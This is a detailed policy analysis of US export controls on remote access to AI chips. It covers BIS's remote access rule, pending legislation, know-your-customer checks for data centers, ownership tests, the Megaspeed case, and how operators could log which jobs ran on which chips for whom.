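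BIS also considered computers exported from the United States on terms that barred nationals of certain countries from using them, even remotely. Those terms still applied when the new owner used the computers to provide a cloud service. BIS made an exception for services that spread work across many machines, if it was impossible to tell which machine a customer was using. The company had told BIS that its software made it impossible to tell, and that it could not see which applications its customers ran.

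This exception depended on a gap in the provider's records. A log of which chips ran each job would fill that gap, and an operator that kept one would find it hard to argue that it could not apply access limits to particular machines.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading. A foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets back the results has not received the software, so the software has not been exported.

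### Does ECRA authorize the remote access rule?

ECRA authorizes BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. According to the summary in the Federal Register, ECRA also lets BIS require licenses and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. Section 744.24 is written to fit these powers, because it requires a license for a transaction in chips and makes the tenant relevant only as part of the chips' intended use. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" on chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

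Under the 2009 opinion, limits on remote use could stay with a computer after export, which gives BIS some support. Both opinions also predate ECRA, and an agency may change its interpretation of its rules. The EAR's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use or end user, which helps BIS defend treating a new tenant as a transfer.

Critics answer that the rule in effect regulates a service. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to claim power over non-US companies that provide remote access, which goes beyond controlling the chips. ECRA covers some services by US persons, but only for listed purposes such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence, and the list does not include ordinary cloud computing.

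BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also counts against the view that it already has authority over remote access. The bill would add remote access to ECRA, and WilmerHale infers that BIS backed it because the agency thought it needed the change. House members said much the same in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsor, Republican Michael Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, said the bill would let the Commerce Department require a license for a Chinese firm to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center. Ten months later, BIS began to license much the same arrangement without the bill.

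A bill that has not passed is weak evidence of what an earlier law means, because lawmakers sometimes want to confirm a power an agency already has. Democrat Gabe Amo, for example, told the House only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. The debate is stronger evidence against BIS's claim that its 2023 restriction always covered some of these rentals, because in January 2026 members of both parties spoke as though Chinese companies could still rent the chips freely.

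BIS's legal position is strongest for new shipments. A supplier that sends 2,000 B200s to Norway is exporting them, and export rules have long taken account of how a buyer will use the goods. BIS's position is weaker when an operator rents out chips it already owns, since BIS must then treat the new rental as a transfer. It is weakest for existing tenants after the 90-day deadline, because neither the hardware nor its use has changed.

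Wiley, another law firm, concludes in Legal 500 that the rule "materially narrows" the earlier exemption for cloud services but does not wholly overturn it. The 2009 position could therefore still protect rentals outside the rule's limits. Requiring every foreign data center to log all its jobs would also be harder to defend than making logging a condition of a license, because a general requirement would regulate the service directly.

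Courts may not settle these questions soon. ECRA exempts BIS's rules from the usual notice-and-comment process and from ordinary judicial review of agency action. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether, but a company that depends on BIS for future licenses may prefer not to sue.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House-passed version of the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, require licenses for it and penalize violations. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The bill covers such use only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

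The bill would reach further than section 744.24 in three ways. It applies to any item under US jurisdiction, so BIS could use it for software as well as chips. BIS would not have to identify a shipment or transfer, which would settle most of the argument about chips already installed. The definition also does not require the item to be abroad, so a Chinese company that used servers in Texas from an office in Shanghai could be covered.

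The bill's text refers to any "foreign person" and names no countries, although Baumgartner told the House that it concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but leaves the standard of intent for criminal cases unchanged. A provider that carelessly let a barred company use its chips could therefore face civil penalties, which would give it a reason to keep good customer records.

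BIS would have to issue regulations to require job logs or customer rechecks, because the act itself would not require them. BIS would also have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the likely economic effects of planned regulations, but it would not need their approval.

The House passed H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51 to 0. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Congress Docket's *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action by June. The bill has a Senate companion, S. 3519, according to *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action.

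POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* records that the 2024 version went to the same Senate committee. It did not become law. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress may restrict remote access through another bill first. On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had cleared three chip measures for the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package.

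The AI Overwatch Act could nonetheless serve part of the same purpose. Eastland writes that it includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. She says it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

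The important details for job logs are whether the final text covers U.S. data centers and whether it requires operators to keep records. A statutory ban would also give BIS firmer authority than its current reading of ECRA does. The Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips, but a company can rent a chip to a barred customer without moving it.

### Emergency powers over cloud services

Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict transactions that involve foreign interests in property. The president can also require people to keep full records of those transactions and hand them over. Unlike ECRA, this law can apply even when no item crosses a border. When BIS advised in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside the EAR, it warned that Treasury Department sanctions might still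 require a license to serve certain people or places.

This route works best for American cloud companies, including their US data centers. The Commerce Department used it in 2024 to propose requiring US cloud providers to identify foreign customers. A similar order could require a provider in Texas to log a Chinese customer's large training runs, which section 744.24 cannot do. The government would find it much harder to impose the order on an Indonesian company that rents chips to a Shanghai startup, because neither party is American.

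Emergency measures are also easier to undo than a statute. A president must renew a declared emergency each year and can revoke the orders based on it, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110. The regulations that BIS amended in January 2026 list the emergency powers act as one of their legal bases, but the rule's explanation relies on ECRA. Citing the act would not by itself turn an export rule into an emergency order on cloud services.

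### Contracts between suppliers and data centers

A supplier can ask for records that no law requires. It could refuse to sell to a data center unless the operator logged large jobs, rechecked its customers every six months and let an auditor inspect the records. The contract could also cover chips already installed, and it could apply both in the United States and abroad.

Nvidia took a step in this direction on 30 November 2026, when it announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement. The requirement applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had previously argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible.

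The remote access rule encourages such terms because suppliers must already collect information about a data center's KYC checks. A supplier could also ask for job records, although privacy law and the operator's promises to its customers may limit what the operator can share.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the operator would need matching terms with its tenants, and the tenants would need them with their own clients. BIS cannot penalize an operator just for breaking a private agreement. The supplier has to enforce it, and might have to cut off a customer that plans to spend billions of dollars on its next order. BIS could give the supplier a stronger incentive to enforce the contract by making it a condition of an export license. A supplier that ignored missing logs would then risk losing its own license as well as the customer's business.

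## Establishing who the customer is

License conditions and contract terms about who may use controlled chips work only if the data center knows who its customers are. Banks have faced the same problem for decades, and most proposals for computing borrow their know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The remote access rule requires suppliers to obtain evidence of a data center's KYC checks, but it does not specify how to conduct those checks.

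### The steps of a customer check

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banks' procedure to computing. Their list can be applied to a simple case in which a Singapore company asks a data center in Malaysia for 400 B200s, which have an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million.

The operator first establishes which legal entity will sign the contract. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and articles of association, along with the names of its directors and senior managers. It then compares these documents with government company registers at home and abroad. This catches forged or outdated papers, but a register often contains only what the company filed.

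Next the operator identifies the company's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use a definition from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, under which a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If a holding company owns the customer, the operator has to find out who owns the holding company, and so on until it reaches individuals. For each one it records the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number. Egan and Heim expected a new FinCEN register of company owners to help, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

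The operator then screens all these names against restricted lists, such as the Entity List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. Aliases matter because a person may use different names in different places. A clean result shows only that no agency has listed the name so far.

The operator also asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. The answer is hard to verify, partly because some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest comparing the stated purpose with what the provider already knows from the order, such as the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and how many hours the customer wants. If the Singapore company says it will run a small chatbot but orders 400 tightly connected chips for three months, the operator has reason to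 ask more questions.

Finally, the operator weighs the risk. Egan and Heim propose that the government define high-risk profiles and require providers to report customers who match them. Possible signs include:

- an owner in a country of concern, or a director affiliated with a research institution there
- internet addresses in such a country, or large amounts of data moving to or from it
- an unclear source of funding
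- a request for far more computing power than leading models need

Some of these signs are weak on their own. A legitimate Singapore company may well have a Chinese director or Chinese clients, so an operator that refused every customer with one such sign would turn away a lot of ordinary business. Unclear funding is a more useful sign because the operator can ask for an explanation and check it.

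### When the customer is a reseller

If the Singapore company plans to resell the computing power, these steps identify the reseller but not the users. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who the contractual customer is and, separately, who ultimately benefits from the computing.

A reseller can also hide how much one company is renting. If it rents 1,000 B200s from a data center and rents out 200 to each of five clients, each client has access to 7.2 million TPP, which is below the 12 million threshold in the remote access rule. But if two of the clients are subsidiaries of one Chinese group, the group has access to 14.4 million. The data center's only customer is the reseller, which would notice the connection only if it had traced the owners of both companies.

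The data center can require the reseller to hand over its client list, or it can let the reseller check its own clients and audit those checks. A client list gives the data center better information, but resellers have a commercial reason to refuse, since the data center could approach their clients directly. An audit protects the list but leaves the data center relying on the reseller's checks.

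### Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require these checks only for the largest users of AI computing. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models, and revising it regularly as training methods improved. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they could estimate total FLOP from their invoices without looking at a customer's code or data.

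Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. INF Tech's 2,304 B200s in Jakarta would reach that total in about 45 days at their peak 16-bit rate. Egan and Heim recommend warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which would come on about day 22 and day 36 if the threshold were set at that total. If the provider had not finished the checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would have to cut off access.

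This total is only a rough guide to the size of a model. A provider that multiplied chip-hours by the peak rate would overstate the computing done. Developers also use much of their computing for experiments, and Egan and Heim note that the total can be two to four times what the training itself uses. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers would use far less or far more than the threshold.

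Unlike the TPP limit in the remote access rule, a threshold based on total FLOP would catch a customer who rents a modest cluster for a long time, but the provider would have to keep measuring the customer's use.

Under the proposal, providers would verify customers and their owners, keep records of whom they served or refused, watch for changes in use, and report high-risk cases. The Commerce Department would set up a unit to write the rules with industry, adjust the threshold, and penalize providers that did not comply. Egan and Heim also suggested rewards for whistleblowers and government spot checks on customers. They recommended requiring providers to get a license before selling above-threshold computing to a company on the Entity List.

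Two problems with bank reporting rules could also arise in cloud computing. US regulators barely enforced the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also evaded the reporting requirement for transactions above $10,000 by splitting them into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly evade reporting by dividing a project among several cloud companies.

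Providers could compare customer lists to find customers they share, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would find a customer that gave both providers the same name or tax number, but it would connect two shell companies only if the providers had also recorded a common owner.

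The comparison with banking has limits. A bank sees the amount of each payment and usually the account that receives it, while a cloud provider may see only that its chips are busy. But banks have to monitor millions of customers, whereas very few companies rent thousands of AI chips, so a provider can investigate each of them closely.

### The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers

Egan and Heim suggested building on an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2021. The order directed the Commerce Department to require US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Commerce published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 that combined this order with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI.

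The first part would have required every US provider of rented computing infrastructure to adopt a written Customer Identification Program. The provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. For companies, it would also identify beneficial owners, using the same tests of 25 percent ownership or substantial control. It would need procedures for refusing or closing accounts it could not verify, and would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, this part had no minimum amount of computing, so it would have covered both ByteDance and a foreign student renting one small server.

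Under the proposal, foreign resellers of US cloud services would have needed their own customer identification programs. The US provider would have had to make sure resellers had these programs and stop working with any that failed to comply.

Each provider would certify its program to Commerce at the start and then every year, and report important changes in between. The annual certification would cover the provider's procedures, so it would not by itself show that anyone had rechecked a particular customer.

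The second part covered AI training. A provider would have 15 days to report any transaction it knew of that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and expected completion dates, and the main type of AI chip. A job log would contain many of the same entries, but the duty covered only very large training runs by foreign customers of US providers.

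Cloud companies and trade associations objected that the identity checks would be expensive and would push foreign customers toward competitors outside the United States. They also found the reporting duty vague, since providers often cannot tell what a customer is training. Others saw a risk of surveillance. Commerce had not finalized the identity checks or the training reports when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the reports, in January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order remained in place, so Commerce still had a basis for the identity checks.

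### California's SB 1047

California came close to imposing similar duties on data centers in the state. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. One section covered operators of computing clusters, which the bill defined as sets of machines connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second and usable for training AI.

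That is about 44,000 B200s at their 16-bit rate. But the definition did not specify a number format, and the chips are twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 36,000 B200s, the size ByteDance planned in Malaysia, would fall below the limit at the 16-bit rate and well above it at the 8-bit rate.

The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

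- record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access
- retain records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
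- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or operate models

SB 1047 would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones, and required operators to recheck customers when they made large use of a cluster rather than on a fixed schedule. Its list of required identity information did not mention beneficial owners, so an operator could have complied by recording a subsidiary's name without finding out who owned it. In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for regulating models by their size and cost, but did not single out the duties on clusters.

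### Four tests of whose company it is

After tracing a customer's owners, an operator still needs a rule for deciding whether the customer counts as Chinese or as part of a restricted company. US rules and proposals use four different tests.

The simplest test is where the customer is headquartered. This is easy to check, but a Chinese company can avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. The remote access rule therefore also applies the test to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, so a company can't avoid the rule by having its ultimate parent there.

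The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025, would extend export restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own 50 percent or more. It covers owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds listed owners' stakes together, so two listed companies with 30 and 20 percent would reach the threshold. Restrictions pass down from a listed company to its subsidiaries but not up to its parent.

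The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) states that the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. The rule concerns exports, so it would mainly affect data centers that buy chips, though an operator could apply the same test to its tenants.

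The fourth test is control, which can come from board seats, voting rights or contracts as well as shares. The KYC checks in the remote access rule and FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner both include control. Control is the hardest test to apply because the relevant agreements are often private.

An ownership chain with three layers shows how the tests can give different results. The customer is an AI company in Singapore. A Singapore holding company owns 60 percent of it, and a European fund owns the rest. A Shenzhen company on the Entity List owns half of the holding company, and a Singaporean founder owns the other half and appoints most of its directors. In a second version, the Shenzhen company owns only 49 percent of the holding company but appoints most of its directors. In both versions, one person in Shenzhen owns all of the Shenzhen company.

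| Test | Shenzhen company owns 50%, founder picks the board | Shenzhen company owns 49% and picks the board |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in China | No | No |
| Ultimate parent in China | Probably not | Yes if control counts, no if only majority ownership does |
| Affiliates Rule, if in force | Restricted | Not restricted, but a red flag |
| Chinese control | No | Yes |
| FinCEN beneficial owner in China | Yes, through a 30% indirect stake | Yes, through a 29.4% indirect stake and control |

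In the first version, the Shenzhen company indirectly owns 30 percent of the customer (50 percent of 60 percent). The Affiliates Rule still covers the customer because it does not multiply the stakes. Kharon, a company that sells screening data, explains that the calculation starts again at each level. The holding company is treated as restricted because a listed company owns half of it, and the customer is then restricted because the holding company owns 60 percent of it.

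In the second version, a change of one percentage point takes the customer outside the Affiliates Rule even though the Shenzhen company has gained control. Under the rule, an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer must still find out the percentage, and must obtain a license if it cannot.

An operator should therefore record the ownership stakes and board rights it finds, as well as its conclusion. If it records only "not Chinese-owned", it will have to repeat the work whenever BIS changes the test.

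### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, bought Nvidia's chips through server makers and rented out computing power. KYC checks could apply both to Megaspeed, as a buyer of chips, and to its customers.

According to business filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* reports that a British Virgin Islands entity belonging to Alice Huang split Megaspeed off from a Chinese gaming company that year. On 10 November 2023, the entity sold Megaspeed to its current Singapore owner, Swiftdata, which was only weeks old. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days later. The same two people are the only listed officers of both Megaspeed and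 Swiftdata.

Nvidia knew that Megaspeed had a Chinese customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia's vetting had considered customer commitments from Alibaba. In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit, which the US government allowed at the time.

Megaspeed is accused mainly of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, but Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the authorities have disclosed no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's trade ministry never gave Megaspeed's local subsidiary a permit to re-export chips and is checking whether any left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. US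 officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, a suspicion the Chinese government calls groundless.

A check of Megaspeed's formal ownership would probably have found nothing disqualifying. Nvidia said in October 2025 that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. If so, it passed the tests of headquarters, ultimate parent and ownership share. Screening against BIS's list would also have found no match, because BIS did not list the company until about two years after the investigation began.

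Asking who controlled the company would have revealed more. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) dates Huang's time as managing director from March to November 2023. Yet the US government describes her as chief executive when its agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she officially left that August. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over server declarations, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that downplayed her role. An operator that relied on the company register would have missed her continuing involvement, but it might have learned of it by asking who ran the company, if it got an honest answer. It would also have had to know that the filings call her Huang Le.

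Megaspeed's finances would also have raised questions. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Megaspeed Was Just 'The Tip of The Iceberg'* reports that Culper Research, a short seller that has bet against Nvidia, attributed most of the increase to $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from an unidentified source and alleged that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary through intermediaries. Internal records seen by Reuters may explain some of the money. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* reports that they include a $2.12 billion refundable deposit in a transaction with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The deposits would have shown how heavily Megaspeed depended on one Chinese group, though large deposits from a customer are not evidence of smuggling.

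Apex would be the decisive name under today's rule because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The records also include an order for 440 Blackwell systems. Even if each contained only eight B200s, their total TPP would be about 127 million, more than ten times the threshold.

Finding a problem also does little good if the company that finds it doesn't tell others. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, after a site visit at which staff seemed unwilling to let it inspect some boxes. Nvidia's general counsel later indicated that the company may not have told its hardware assembly partners. That November, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips in shipments from one of those partners.

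The contract records that name Apex do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether any hardware went to China. Even a complete customer file on Megaspeed and Apex would have left both questions unanswered.

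## Recording which job ran for whom

With a job log, the customer file would also show what the customer ran on the chips and when. Data centers already keep many of the records needed for such a log, because they use them for billing and maintenance.

Suppose an AI company in Singapore passes its KYC checks and trains a language model on 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center for 30 days. The table shows what this job's log entry could contain and which existing system would supply each field.

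| Field | Entry for this job | Existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Verified entity | Legal name, registration number and ultimate parent | KYC file, once matched to the account |
| Account | Customer 0417 | Billing system |
| Submitting credential | The key or certificate used to submit the job | Cloud audit log or job scheduler |
| Chip identifiers | Serial numbers of 1,000 H100s | Job scheduler for the servers, chip telemetry for the serial numbers |
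| Start and end times | 1 March, 09:00, to 31 March, 09:00 | Job scheduler |
| Chip-hours | 720,000 | Billing system or job scheduler |
| Network grouping | 125 servers of eight chips on one high-speed network | Network configuration |
| Declared purpose | Training a language model for the company's own use | None |
| Estimated FLOP | 1.0 × 10^24 | None, but the operator can calculate it |

### Where the fields come from

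Heim and colleagues reviewed what cloud providers collect, using conversations with providers, public information and privacy policies. They judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing records, which show the hardware ordered and the hours used. Customers can falsify much of the identity information they supply, so the chip-hours in a log entry may be more reliable than the company name.

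A cloud audit log lists customers' requests to the provider, such as an order to start 125 servers, with the account and key behind each request. It usually doesn't show which programs ran on the servers. The job scheduler records who submitted each job, which servers it used, and when it began and ended. Schedulers often identify servers but not individual chips, so the operator also needs telemetry or a hardware inventory to find the chips' serial numbers. If a server fails on day 12 of a job and the operator replaces it, the job's entry should list the chips in both servers, with the dates each server was used.

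The network grouping matters because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. According to Heim and colleagues, the network layout indicates whether two servers could have worked on the same job, and the traffic between them helps show whether they did. A thousand chips on one fast network could have trained a single large model, but if slow connections separated them, they more likely ran many smaller jobs.

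Billing uses account numbers, the scheduler uses usernames and server names, and telemetry uses serial numbers. To produce a job log, the operator has to match these identifiers and then connect the account to the legal entity in the KYC file.

The customer would have to declare the purpose, because no existing system records it. The declaration should also name any client the work is for, since the remote access rule covers computing power provided "for" a covered company. A busy cluster may run thousands of small jobs a day, so an operator could collect the automatic fields for every job and ask for declarations only for jobs above a certain size.

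### Estimating the FLOP

The operator can estimate the size of the Singapore company's job by multiplying four numbers:

1,000 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The second number is the H100's peak rate on 16-bit numbers, and the last is the number of seconds in 30 days. The 0.40 is the utilization, the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve, and is the least certain of the four. The total would be about 7.7 × 10^23 at 30 percent utilization and about 1.3 × 10^24 at 50 percent.

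Heim and colleagues describe two ways to make such an estimate. A provider can assume a typical utilization and take everything else from its billing records. It can also measure activity directly, using counters in the chips that record how many instructions they execute, or readings of how much data moves in and out of memory. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, although calibrating the readings for a particular device may help. Even direct measurements give only an upper limit for a particular job, since some operations may have served another purpose.

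### Capacity thresholds and training-run thresholds

The Singapore company's 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, which exceeds the 12 million threshold in the remote access rule. If the company had a parent in Shanghai, providing this cluster would require a license. Yet at 40 percent utilization, the cluster would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. To finish in 90 days, the company would need about 32,500 H100s, with an aggregate TPP 43 times the 12 million threshold.

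An operator can check a capacity threshold when it signs a contract, before anyone submits a job. A training-run threshold depends on computation already done, so the operator has to know how long the chips ran, how heavily they were used and which jobs belonged to the same run.

Grouping jobs by training run can be difficult. Large runs often stop when hardware fails and restart from the last saved copy of the model, and each restart may appear in the scheduler as a new job. A run that restarted 10 times could produce 11 entries, none of which shows the run's full size. The log would need another field linking each job to the run it continues, and usually only the customer could fill it in.

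A developer could also divide a run among providers. Suppose it trains a model on 32,500 H100s at one provider for 30 days, then moves the partly trained model to a second and a third provider for 30 days each. The whole run reaches 10^26 operations, but each provider's log shows only about 3.3 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. Each provider would then see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about three months, even though it left after one.

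### What engineers mean by workload identity

In software engineering, workload identity has a narrower meaning than in this policy discussion. It is a way for a running program to prove to other software which program it is. For example, a storage system has to decide whether to let a training program fetch data. Giving the program a permanent password is risky because anyone who copied it could use it for months.

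The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, or SPIFFE, is a widely used open standard for identifying programs. Under SPIFFE, a program receives a signed digital document containing its name, often with a private key it can use to prove that the document belongs to it. The documents and keys expire quickly and the system replaces them automatically, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.

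A SPIFFE name identifies a "trust domain" and a program within it. The trust domain can represent an organization, a department or a single computing environment with its own signing authority. One name can cover a program that runs on many machines, so all 125 servers in the Singapore company's job could share a name.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that the signing authority checks properties of the program requesting a credential before issuing it. Other software can then verify the signature using the authority's public keys.

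### Connecting a credential to a company

SPIFFE identifies programs and does not establish which legal entity is responsible for them. A data center operator could add that connection in four steps:

1. The operator completes its KYC checks on the Singapore company and files the legal name, registration number and owners under customer number 0417.
2. It reserves a group of program names for that customer, all of which contain the number 0417.
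3. The scheduler accepts jobs under 0417 only from people the company has authorized, and it obtains a new credential for each job.
4. The log stores the credential's ID with the job number, the chips and the times.

An investigator with a chip's serial number and a date could then find the job, the customer number and the company's owners. One SPIFFE credential format supports this search because each credential carries an ID that an auditor can match to the issuer's records. The match is not always exact, since two copies of a program on the same server may receive credentials with the same ID.

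The operator would have to control the signing authority. If the tenant ran its own, it could choose any names, and a valid signature would show only that the tenant's system had approved the program.

Short-lived credentials would also help an operator enforce a recertification decision. If a customer no longer qualified, the operator could stop issuing new credentials. A program already running might continue for a while, but it would soon lose access to storage and other services that require a current credential. The operator would still have to take the customer's servers out of use to be certain the job had stopped.

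### What a valid credential does not prove

Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload credential "authenticates the container and not the content". A container is the package in which a program runs. The Singapore company's credential could be valid while the program trained a model for a client in Shenzhen. The log would correctly identify the company that submitted the job, but it would include information about the client only if the company declared it.

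The credential may also be misleading about who submitted the job. SPIFFE relies on the operator to isolate programs well enough to stop one from stealing another's credentials, without specifying how. Credential sharing is a more ordinary problem. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6 percent of organizations run their AI agents on shared keys. If several agents and employees can submit training jobs with the same key, a log of the key used can't show which of them submitted a particular job.

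One possible remedy is a chain of signed permissions. The Shenzhen client would authorize the Singapore company, the company would authorize a contractor, and the contractor would authorize the program that submits the job. Each permission should allow no more than the one before it. Otsuka and colleagues find that existing standards handle a single step well, but no deployed standard verifies a chain of several.

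Even a working standard would help only if the parties used it. A client that wanted to stay hidden could pay the Singapore company under an ordinary consulting contract and collect the finished model on a hard drive, without ever authorizing anything on the data center's systems. Financial records and the contract would be better evidence of who benefited.

### How the type of service affects the records

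How much of the log a provider can complete by itself depends on what it rents out.

| Information | Provider runs the scheduler | Provider rents out whole machines | Landlord leases out a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Each account holder | The tenant | The tenant |
| Individual jobs | Times, chips and submitting account | Only if the tenant shares its records | Only if the tenant shares its records |
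| Chip activity | Detailed readings for each job | Power use and network traffic | Power use of the building |
| FLOP | An estimate for each job | An upper limit for the whole lease | A rough estimate at best |
| Code and data | Not normally | No | No |

A provider that runs the scheduler can complete almost every automatic field. It could record more if it also controlled the training software. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that produces a signed record of every training job. The record covers the data, any starting model, the settings, the software environment, the resources used and the finished model. It also contains a digital fingerprint of each file, so an outsider can detect later changes.

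In tests, the prototype reliably detected unauthorized changes and barely slowed training. But it works only because customers cannot run their own code. They upload data and settings, and the platform runs one of a few approved programs for fairly simple classification and prediction tasks. A company developing a frontier language model would probably not accept these limits, because much of its work is writing new training code.

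A provider that rents out whole machines usually has no list of jobs, but it can measure the power each machine uses and the traffic between machines without access to the tenant's software, according to Heim and colleagues. It can also calculate the maximum amount of computation the tenant could have performed. Over a five-year lease, 1,000 H100s running continuously at their peak rate could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The provider could not determine from that figure whether the tenant had trained one model or several hundred.

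To obtain a job log, the provider would have to require one in the lease. The tenant could export the records from its scheduler each month, and the provider could compare them with its own power and network readings. Because the tenant would be recording its own activities, missing or false entries would be a greater concern.

A landlord may supply a building, electricity and cooling but no chips, and may know only how much power the tenant uses. In that case the tenant has to buy its own chips, so the ordinary controls on shipments apply to it directly. If the tenant is a cloud company, it becomes the operator that keeps records on its own customers. If it is an AI developer working only for itself, no outside company keeps a log. Heim and colleagues argue that developers should not be able to avoid oversight by describing their computing as internal use.

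### Cloud companies as record keepers

Heim and colleagues proposed record keeping as one of four roles for cloud companies, along with securing AI systems, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. A record keeper would collect and organize information about its customers and their use of computing power, but would not have to analyze it. Verification would require the company to check, for example, whether a job matched the customer's description.

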